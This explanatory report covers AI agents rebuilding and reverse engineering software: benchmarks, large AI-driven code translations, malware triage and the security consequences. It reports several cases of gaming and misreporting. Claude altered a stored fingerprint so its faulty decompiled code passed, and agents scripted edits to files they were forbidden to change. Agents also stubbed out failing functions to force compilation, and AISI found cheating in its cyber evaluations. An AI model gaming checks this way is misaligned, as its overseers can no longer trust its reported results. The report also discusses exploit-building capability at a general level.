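An agent that can run the original program has a precise description of what to build, which engineers rarely get. Adamczewski describes MirrorCode as a way to ask whether AI can do anything in software engineering if people tell it very precisely what to do. He thinks this precision helps agents keep working for so long because they can tell how much progress they have made.

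Most projects start with much less. Suppose a shop asks an engineer to write order_total, the shipping function from the first section, and says only that large orders should ship free. The engineer has to notice that the request doesn't say how large an order must be, whether the amount includes tax, or whether a customer loses free shipping if a discount code brings a 52-dollar order down to 48. Someone then has to decide. An agent that rebuilds the function can find all the answers by trying a few orders, and it doesn't need to ask whether those answers are sensible.

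The work is still demanding. Epoch AI points out that an agent that can't see the source code can't translate the original piece by piece, so it has to devise a structure for the entire program. It also has to find behaviour that nobody has described. On the largest tasks, it has to correct its own mistakes over days while working through many times more text than its context window can hold.

METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Rebuilding an interpreter fits that description well, so MirrorCode tests sustained engineering, but on a problem that someone else has already defined.

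### Programs seen only on screen

Agents seem especially weak at finding program behaviour that hasn't been described to them, judging by two benchmarks in which they rebuild games. A player can learn a game's rules only from what happens on the screen, and may have to get quite far to see some of them.

*GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 25 web games, each at five levels of difficulty. The agent can click, press keys, reset the game and take screenshots, but it gets no description of the rules. Within two hours it must submit a web page that plays like the original and a list of the rules it has worked out. Language models then score how well the list matches the real rules, how many of those rules the code implements, and how closely the screenshots match.

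| Model | Written rules | Rules in the code | Appearance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

Every model copied the games' appearance better than their rules, so a screenshot makes a rebuilt game look more faithful than it is. Taking more screenshots did not by itself lead to higher scores. Opus 4.8 took an average of 23 per game, while Grok 4.5 took 74 and scored less than half as much. From the easiest level to the hardest, Opus 4.8's score fell only slightly, from 72.1 to 68.6, while Grok 4.5's fell from 35.9 to 15.5.

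GameReplica's judges check for a rule by reading the code, so a rule could count as present and still work badly in play. *GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the same scenarios in the original and the copy, records both, and has a model compare the videos. It uses 100 open-source games, 48 of them in 3D. The best of seven systems, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, scored 55 out of 100.

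Astra earned 70% of the points in each game's opening scenario but only 46% in scenarios that required getting further. To separate how well Astra played from how well it built, Lu and colleagues checked which gameplay had appeared on screen while it played the original. Astra reproduced more than 90% of the gameplay it had seen, whether from the opening or later. But it had seen only 28% of the gameplay in the openings and 11% of the rest.

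The agents could have played for longer. Their longest single playthroughs had a median length of 21 to 144 seconds, depending on the system, and in 691 of 700 runs the agent declared the work finished. The models in ProgramBench's first tests similarly stopped early.

Astra also earned many points for behaviour it hadn't seen. Excluding the points for running without errors, it earned about 54% of those available, but at most about 25% could have come from behaviour that appeared in its play. It may have guessed the rest from how similar games work, or remembered some of these public games from training. The model that reviewed its play may also have been too strict about what counted as seen. Guessing works better for ordinary rules than for unusual ones. Astra earned 81% of the points for rules that come up in ordinary play, but 60% for rules that apply only under particular conditions.

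These results are also evidence against using size to measure difficulty. The number of things Lu and colleagues checked in a game did not correlate with its average score. Scores were higher when more of the game was visible in its opening.

A command-line program is easier to explore than a game, because its documentation lists most of its features and a single command can reach any of them. An agent that can rebuild gotree therefore may not be able to rebuild a program with a graphical interface, even a much shorter one.

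### Work without a reference program

*Real-SWE*, a benchmark that uses private code licensed from companies, provides the nearest contrast with ordinary engineering. The agent has to change an existing product, following short instructions that Specific Labs calls slightly underspecified in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026).

In one task, a billing service has been issuing invoices without tax. Some of the businesses that use it set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some charge no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever business they buy from. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still send the invoice. The agent has to find out how the existing code represents all of this and make its change without breaking anything.

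Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. Each model tried only ten tasks, eight times each, so Fable's lead over Astra is four attempts out of 80. Specific Labs, a vendor, chose the tasks.

Real-SWE and MirrorCode tasks differ in length, budget and grading, and benchmark builders can make either kind as hard as they like, so comparing 38.8% with a MirrorCode score does not show whether ordinary work is harder or by how much. Real-SWE is more useful for showing which skills a rebuilding test leaves out, such as learning a company's conventions and changing code that other people depend on. But its tasks still have automatic checks, and any behaviour the checks require must be stated or reasonably discoverable.

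Work that can't be checked automatically seems to be even harder for models. For its November report, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from rebuilding software, but engineers use this kind of judgement when they decide what to build.

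Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the gap by comparing METR-style estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with data from inside two AI companies. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The direction of the gap is plausible, since METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and found that agents did worse on messier ones. Its size is much less certain, because the estimates were extrapolated from a general index of model capability, not measured by METR, and the companies may define a task or a success differently.

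### What the rebuilt code looks like

Engineers also have to write code that other people can work with. Yang and colleagues compared the code that models wrote for ProgramBench with the original code, using only the models' versions that passed at least 75% of the tests. That left 207 of the 1,800 runs at launch, covering 88 programs.

| Median | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
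| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Levels of folders | 2 | 1 |

In 85% of cases the replacement was shorter than the original. The models also wrote far fewer functions. Opus 4.7's replacements had a median of 39 functions, compared with 133 in the originals, and GPT 5.4's had 9, compared with 88.

One reading is that the models design software badly. Programmers divide code into files and functions so they can find things, test parts separately and change one part without disturbing the others. A program crammed into one or two files loses many of these benefits. A benchmark that ends when the agent submits its work may not reveal the problem, but someone adding a feature a year later would run into it.

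The other reading is that the agents gave the code only as much structure as they needed, because their goal was narrower than the original developers'. Those developers may have needed to support several operating systems, allow for future features and let many people work at the same time. An agent working alone only has to reproduce the behaviour once, on one machine, and splitting 1,173 lines into 15 files would not help it do that.

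Design doesn't explain all of the difference in length. Python, the most common language for the replacements, usually needs fewer lines than C, Go or Rust. A replacement can also fail a quarter of the tests and still be in the comparison, so some are probably short because they lack features.

Function length is a better clue to whether a model wrote economically or designed its code poorly. A model that simply left out what it didn't need should have written fewer functions of about the usual length. GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.7 roughly fit this pattern, with functions that were on average 8% and 16% longer than the originals. Sonnet 4.6's were 46% longer and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62% longer, which looks more like poor design, with long functions that should have been divided up. The comparison covers only the launch models, and mostly shorter programs, so it may not describe the code that newer models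 write.

A direct test would be to time engineers adding the same feature to the original and to the replacement. Neither ProgramBench nor MirrorCode grades such a test. ProgramBench also doesn't grade speed or memory use, and neither benchmark checks security. A rebuilt image converter could match the original on every test and still contain a memory error that lets an attacker take over the computer with a specially made file.

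## Reverse engineering and large rewrites outside benchmarks

In a real project, people use the code an agent writes and may run into faults that no test covered. In 2026, several engineers published detailed accounts of building or rewriting very large programs with AI. The agents could usually read the original source code, so most of this work was not reverse engineering. Fewer accounts describe work from a binary alone, and most of those are harder to check.

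### Translating Bun

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The Rust compiler rejects many mistakes of this kind, so in May 2026 he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

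Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. He tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two reviewers checked what another copy had written. Sumner watched the process and read much of the code. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work. Once, when he asked them to make everything compile, they began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.

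Bun already had a large test suite in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite runs nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once it passed the suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

By July he knew of 19 things the port had broken, all since fixed. The tests had apparently missed every one. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Another came from a temporary value an agent had left in the code. That value cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

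Sumner says Bun's new code feels very similar to the old, because the agents followed the original file by file. That helps engineers maintain the rebuilt code, but it also means the agents kept a design that people had made. The port is evidence that agents can translate half a million lines of code, but not that they can decide how to organise a program of that size.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, but some of his account has outside support. He wrote that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public.

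### Translating the Copilot runtime

GitHub's project was about as large but more gradual. The Copilot runtime is the scaffold behind GitHub's coding agents. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led its translation from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and Copilot's own agents wrote most of the new code. Toub (2026) argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to Toub's own figures, reported by the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026) in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the project used about $120,000 in tokens and took roughly three weeks of his time, when it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

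Toub's team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the rewrite. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Sumner had rejected this incremental approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. But it lets users try each part soon after the agents finish it, so faults should be easier to trace.

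GitHub advertised the result as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this only narrowly true, since Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let programs in other languages use the runtime. He points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. As with Bun, the team had to rely heavily on tests to check the new code.

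A third translation comes from the bank JP Morgan Chase, a customer of AI companies. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) describe how their team there used a language model to translate the Codex coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. The team used the new agent's scores on public benchmarks to decide what to improve. Those scores measure how well the agent does its job, but the translation could leave out a feature that the benchmarks never use without lowering them. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the sixteenfold reduction in code is due to Python's brevity and how much to missing features.

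### Building a C compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* a project in which the agents had no source code to translate. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. He reports that they produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

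Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the scaffold, and let the agents choose what to work on. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to fix. But when the agents moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, a long-established compiler, build most of the Linux files and the new compiler build the rest. If the system failed, at least one of the bugs had to involve the files the new compiler had built, so each agent could work on a different set of files.

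This use of GCC resembles ProgramBench, where an agent can also run a trusted program and compare results. But Carlini's agents did not have to learn from GCC what a C compiler should do, because C has a published standard and the models' training data probably included the source code of several compilers.

The compiler still needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces are slower than GCC's even when GCC does no optimisation. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, a problem Carlini tried hard to solve but did not fully overcome. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

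| | C compiler | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents started from | Tests and general knowledge of C | Zig source code | TypeScript source code |
| New Rust code | 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 2 weeks | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of running the models | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| What people did | Designed the tests and scaffold | Planned and supervised the port | Led it, reviewed changes, built connections |

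Bun and the Copilot runtime are translations, and the compiler is new construction. An agent translating order_total, the shipping function from the first section, can read the comment about free shipping, while an agent reverse engineering the function has to infer what the comment says. Translation is still difficult because the new language may treat familiar-looking code differently. Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour.

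### Project Ire and malware

In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype agent that uses decompilers and other tools to decide whether a file is malicious, without any clues about the file's origin. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests of the agent's precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that it flags).

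| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

In the first test, the malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The second test is closer to an analyst's job because it used files that Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify and that were due to go to human experts. All of these files were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have seen them in training. The agent worked without human help.

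Judging from the figures for the hard files, a little over half were malicious, so Ire caught roughly 570 malicious files and missed about 1,600. Its high precision depends on that proportion. If only one file in twenty had been malicious and Ire's error rates had stayed the same, about three-quarters of its warnings would have been false alarms.

Reaching a verdict also requires less understanding than SRE-Bench's malware task, where the agent must write a working cleanup tool. One of Microsoft's published reports covers a program that shuts down antivirus software. Ire found the code that does this and correctly called the program malicious, but misread another function as a defence against analysts. A separate checking tool flagged that claim as unsupported, and the developers later fixed the decompiler rules behind the mistake. The error didn't affect the verdict, but it could have misled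 someone who needed to know exactly what the program does.

Microsoft built the agent, ran both tests and plans to use it in its Defender security products. The company says Ire was the first reverse engineer on its staff, human or machine, to make a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular sample from a sophisticated group of attackers. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that the agent had contradicted a human expert several times and turned out to be right. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the expert was right.

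The tests are also more than a year old. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since solved most of SRE-Bench's malware binaries, so a recall of 0.26 probably doesn't reflect what a current model could do with the same files.

### Claude Mythos and closed-source products

In April 2026 Anthropic described using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to look for vulnerabilities in commercial software without access to the source code. The model first wrote plausible source code for a stripped binary. Anthropic then gave it both the reconstructed source and the original binary, and asked it to find vulnerabilities and check the reconstruction against the binary. This check is sensible because Liu and colleagues found decompiled functions in which a known bug had disappeared.

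Anthropic reports that the model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. The reported findings included ways to crash servers remotely, firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones, and combinations of flaws that let an ordinary user take over a desktop computer. These targets matter far more than benchmark programs, and many such products have millions of lines of code.

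Outsiders could not check any of this at the time because the flaws were all still unpatched and undisclosed. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of two documents about the flaws, which will let anyone confirm that the documents existed in April once Anthropic releases them. The fingerprints do not show what the documents contain. Anthropic ran the model several times on each target, but it does not say how many products it tried, how many failures there were or how much people helped.

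Anthropic has better evidence for its findings as a whole. It hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to software makers, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic does not separate open-source from closed-source findings in that sample. It also keeps a public tally, which listed 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities on 2 November, 629 of them patched (Anthropic, 2026). The tally covers only open-source projects, where the model could read the code. It makes the closed-source claims more believable, but it is not direct evidence of reverse engineering.

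Even if the claims are entirely right, they don't show that the model understood a whole browser or operating system, because finding one flaw doesn't require that.

### Decompiling old games

Hobbyists have produced some of the best-documented work on binaries. Chris Lewis spent nearly two years decompiling Snowboard Kids 2, a racing game for the Nintendo 64. Lewis explains in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that the goal was a "matching" decompilation. As in *Decaf*, the C code for each function has to compile to exactly the same bytes as in the original game. For Snowboard Kids 2, it has to do so with the old compiler that the game's developers probably used.

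Late in 2025, Lewis began leaving Claude to work through the functions unattended, sometimes for more than eight hours. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, he reports making more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. The share of the code that was matched soon rose from about 25% to 58%.

It then almost stopped at about 75%. In February 2026, when 124 functions remained, Lewis described the obstacles in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*. Claude largely gave up on functions of over 1,000 instructions and did badly on graphics and some kinds of mathematics. Matching a function was also sometimes harder than understanding it. Lewis knew that one function of only 86 instructions calculated an inverse square root, but after months of trying, neither Lewis nor Claude had found C code that compiled to the same bytes.

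Claude also cheated when it could not match one function, by changing the stored fingerprint of the original game so that its own faulty version appeared correct. Lewis had to throw away everything the agents did after that. He then blocked changes to the fingerprint, but agents sometimes got around his other restrictions, for example by writing a script to edit a forbidden file. Epoch AI's decision to score MirrorCode submissions out of the agent's reach therefore seems wise.

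All the functions matched by the end of May. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis credits coding agents with greatly speeding up the work, but considers the community of Nintendo 64 decompilers more important than any model. Its members answered his questions, explained the tools and decompiled some functions themselves, including several of the last ten. An OpenAI model at its "xhigh" reasoning setting was the most effective model on those ten.

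Lewis writes on his blog that he then decompiled the original Snowboard Kids in 84 days. Better models may explain part of the speedup, but he also had the tools and experience from the first project, and the two games may share some code.

Even with a complete match, many functions in Snowboard Kids 2 still have tool-generated names, and a few contain odd instructions that exist only to make the compiler produce the right bytes. While documenting the game's cheat codes as part of the cleanup, Lewis found a previously unknown one, the kind of hidden feature that SRE-Bench's dungeon game includes on purpose.

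### How far to trust these accounts

Mistakes in real projects affect users. If an agent breaks Bun, Bun's users notice, and if Ire flags a harmless driver, someone's computer may stop working properly. Benchmarks can't reproduce that kind of scrutiny, but they record every failure, which published accounts of real projects rarely do.

Sumner started the Bun port as a week-long trial and did not expect it to work. If it had failed, he might never have written about it. Nobody knows how many engineers have tried something similar and given up. Carlini and Lewis tell us more about failures. Carlini reports that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and that Opus 4.5 still could not compile any large project. Lewis wrote about the functions he had failed on while he was still stuck.

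Many of the people reporting these successes work for companies that sell AI products. Anthropic employs Sumner and Carlini, and Microsoft owns Project Ire and GitHub. This probably affects which projects they publicise, but it doesn't make their figures wrong, and Sumner describes several failures in detail. Lewis and the JP Morgan team do not have the same commercial interest.

The estimated savings are weaker evidence than the costs, because Sumner and Toub could count the tokens they paid for but had to guess how long people would have taken. Such guesses can easily be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that should take nine months can take more than two years, because other engineers keep adding features to the old version.

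Personal experience is also an unreliable way to learn which methods work. In GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, another person who decompiles games found it hard to tell whether a change to the instructions had helped or harmed the model, and built a test of 60 functions to find out.

In these accounts, as with MirrorCode's visible tests, agents worked longest and most productively when a computer could check their progress. Bun had a test suite, as did Carlini's agents, and Lewis could compare bytes. Microsoft, by contrast, stresses that no program can check a verdict on malware, and Ire missed most of the malicious files in its harder test. As in the benchmarks, the last few per cent took disproportionate effort. The C compiler passed 99% of most test suites but could not fully replace GCC, and Claude Opus 4.7's version of gotree similarly passed all but one of its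 tests.

The projects outside benchmarks exceed the benchmarks most in size. Bun had about 33 times as many lines as gotree, and it has stayed in use long enough for people to find the mistakes. But the agents working on it could read the source code. Among the cases here, Snowboard Kids 2 and its predecessor are the only whole programs recovered from a binary, and recovering Snowboard Kids 2 took volunteers as well as agents.

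## What the results mean for attackers and defenders

Reading a binary does no harm by itself. To attack someone through a closed-source program, an attacker has to understand the relevant part of it, find a flaw, turn the flaw into an exploit (code that uses the flaw to gain access or control), and reach a target whose owner hasn't installed a fix. A benchmark usually tests only one of these steps.

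### From a benchmark score to an attack

SRE-Bench measures how well agents understand large and often protected binaries. Spence and colleagues left out exploitation because a combined score would mix reverse engineering with a separate skill. The firmware task comes closest to an attack, since the agent has to take control of an invented chip. But the designers made sure there was a way to do this, and a real device may not have one that an agent could find.

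ProgramBench and MirrorCode resemble an attack less because both forbid the agent from reading the binary. They test whether an agent can keep working for hours or days and infer a program's rules from its behaviour. Attackers need persistence too, but an agent that rebuilds jq perfectly hasn't learned where the original mishandles memory. The rebuilt program may be in another language and have different flaws.

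Most tests of an agent's ability to find and exploit flaws supply source code. ExploitGym, for example, has 869 challenges based on known flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent gets source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to build an exploit from these. Success on ExploitGym doesn't show that the agent could have found the flaw in a binary. Spence and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 as strong at source-code security, yet each solved less than a third of its graded binaries in the public comparison.

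Simulated networks test whether an agent can reach a target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its newest results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers reviewed its security and did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

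AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed. The test also didn't measure the ability to read binaries separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

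### Secret source code and protection

Attackers often target software whose source code they can't see. The US government keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and Spence and colleagues report that 46.5% of them are in products from vendors that do not release source code. They also cite a Google review of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. More than 48% of the zero-days in 2025 affected proprietary enterprise software.

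These figures show that keeping source code secret hasn't stopped attackers from getting in. They don't show that closed-source software is less safe, because that comparison depends on how much software of each kind is in use and how much attackers want to break into it. They also don't show how often attackers had to read machine code, because some flaws, such as a login page that accepts the wrong password, can be found just by trying them.

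The best evidence on how much keeping source code secret slows a model down comes from real security fixes. In the Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models recent fixes and asked them to trigger and then exploit the original flaws. Some fixes were for the open-source browser Firefox, and others for the kernel, or core, of Windows, which is closed-source.

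| | Firefox (source code available) | Windows kernel (binary only) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Triggered by Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Exploited by Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Triggered by Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Exploited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did about as well without source code as with it. The comparison is rough because the flaws and the definition of an exploit both differed. The Windows binaries also came with Microsoft's public list of function names, which a stripped program would lack.

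More importantly, the model could tell from each fix where to look, while an attacker searching for an unknown flaw has no such hint. The main evidence for that harder case is Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview finding flaws in closed-source products, an account that outsiders could not check.

Secrecy still has one practical benefit. A closed-source vendor can keep a fix private until the update is ready. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts fixes into its public source code before it ships them to users, and the median gap for the fixes in the study was 19 days. Attackers who follow the code can start work before users can update.

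Vendors can also protect a binary with encryption or disguised code. On SRE-Bench, protection barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's score but raised its cost per completed task by half, to about $3. An extra dollar won't deter an attacker willing to pay $2,000, roughly what each Windows exploit cost Xiao and colleagues. But protection reduced most other models' scores to nearly zero in the public comparison, so it may stop attackers who have only a weaker model.

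Spence and colleagues designed their protections so that what an analyst learns from one build is hard to reuse on the next. A vendor that changed the protection with every release could force attackers to repeat their work each time, though nobody seems to have tested this on agents. The same methods slow down honest auditors, and malware authors use them against defenders.

### What attackers learn from a patch

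A security patch replaces faulty code with corrected code. Anyone with both versions can compare them, and the differences point to the flaw. Suppose an update to order_total, the shipping function from the first section, adds a check that rejects orders with a negative subtotal. A reader who compares the versions learns that the old one accepted such orders, and everyone who hasn't updated is still running it. Security researchers call a publicly disclosed flaw of this kind an N-day.

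This comparison used to take scarce experts a long time. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and they cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. In their own Windows test, Mythos Preview triggered its first flaw in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. The eight exploits cost $15,700. The six-hour figure uses the model's fastest attempt at each flaw and excludes about two hours of preparation.

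Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 21 Windows flaws, and its eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, which goes slightly further than these results support. The Windows exploits also work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. As the researchers acknowledge, an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

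Even so, defenders have been relying on the time attackers need to build an exploit, and that time is getting shorter. The Hacker News (2026) cites a Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier. If an organisation takes 43 days to install a patch and attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the organisation is exposed for 13 days. If attackers need only one day, it is exposed for 42 days. To get back to 13 days, it would have to install the patch within two weeks.

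Some organisations can install security patches quickly. Firefox downloads its own updates, and Mozilla has moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart on day 11. But a factory may be able to stop its machines only during scheduled maintenance, and a hospital may have to wait for a device's maker to issue new firmware.

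Faster patching also does nothing about the flaws that organisations never patch. According to The Hacker News, organisations fully patch only 26% of the flaws known to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of flaws instead, for example by moving critical code to a language such as Rust that prevents many memory errors. Jarred Sumner had the same aim when he used agents to translate Bun.

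Cheaper analysis may also change which flaws attackers try to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. Triggering a flaw usually only crashes the machine, so this doesn't prove the ratings wrong, but the model also built a full exploit for a flaw in the lowest category. Administrators who use these ratings to decide what to patch first may be delaying some updates they should install sooner.

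### What defenders gain

Many defenders have only the binary to work with, so they stand to gain a great deal from the same abilities. Malware analysts are the clearest case. Spence and colleagues cite a count of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. Astra averaged $13.50 per binary in SRE-Bench's public comparison, and at that rate studying every sample would cost about $10 million a day. Cheap automatic filters will therefore still handle most samples, many of which are presumably near copies of one another. Agents should be more useful on the files that the filters can't classify, and Microsoft tested Project Ire on files of this kind.

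Agents could also help clean up after an infection. On SRE-Bench's malware task, Astra's cleanup tools succeeded completely in 88% of attempts without safeguards. A responder would still want to test such a tool on a copy of the system first, because one from the other 12% might leave part of the infection behind or damage a file the owner needs.

Most buyers never commission a firmware audit because audits are expensive. A hospital choosing a patient monitor like the Contec CMS8000 can't read the monitor's source code and probably employs nobody who can read its machine code. The strongest models completed every attempt at SRE-Bench's firmware task when run without safeguards. The task covers only one invented chip, so it is weak evidence about devices in general. But if agents can do even part of an audit reliably, buyers could check far more devices and isolate faulty ones from the rest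 of the network while they wait for a fix.

When software is abandoned, nobody is left to fix it, and its users may even lose access to their own files. The strongest models nearly always wrote SRE-Bench's missing decompressor successfully, a task close to recovering data from a format whose maker has gone out of business. Another SRE-Bench task, writing a client for an undocumented network protocol, resembles writing new control software for an old device.

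ProgramBench and MirrorCode suggest that the owner of an unsupported tool could also replace it with a new program that behaves the same way. The owner would then have source code again and could choose a safer language. But the replacement would need its own security review, because neither benchmark checks for vulnerabilities and an agent that copies behaviour faithfully may copy a dangerous feature too.

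Vendors of current products have an advantage over attackers because they can search their own source code before release. That advantage is largest when models handle source code much better than binaries, and it shrinks as models improve at reading machine code. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. In Anthropic's November tally of vulnerabilities in open-source projects, developers had patched only about one in eight. If agents find flaws faster than people can fix them, defenders will gain less than the discovery rate suggests.

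### Who can check their work

An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works. Xiao and colleagues graded the Windows exploits by running each one on a fresh machine and checking whether an ordinary user had gained full control. An analyst who believes a function is a harmless diagnostic feature has no equivalent way to test that belief.

Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. Suppose that understanding a program, finding a flaw, exploiting it and reaching a target each have an independent 50% chance of success per attempt. An attacker who tries each step once has about a 6% chance of completing all four. One who can recognise failure and try each step up to four times has about a 77% chance. Similarly, Astra scores 88% on SRE-Bench with one attempt and 99% with four, but an analyst who can't test its answers gets only the 88%.

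Defenders can check some kinds of work, for example by running a crashing input on a repaired program. Negative conclusions, such as that a patient monitor has no backdoor or that a piece of malware does nothing beyond what was found, are much harder to confirm. One working exploit is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but a failed search may simply have missed it. Purpose is also hard to confirm. CISA and Claroty examined the same IP address in the CMS8000's firmware and disagreed about whether it was a backdoor.

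Attackers can practise on a copy of the product, but a failed attempt on a live target may alert its owner, and even a successful intruder can't be sure that nobody has noticed. In testing reported in OpenAI's system card, the security company Irregular gave Astra 22 short challenges. Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and on simulated network attacks, but only 52% on evading detection. The set is small, but the results suggest that watching a network closely is still worthwhile.

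Agents can also fool automatic checks. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Xiao and colleagues used another model to review the Windows exploits for tricks. An attacker who relies on an agent might have to do the same.

### What official assessments cover

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. SRE-Bench is one of four public benchmarks that OpenAI used in the assessment. On its pass@4 measure, Astra needed about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol.

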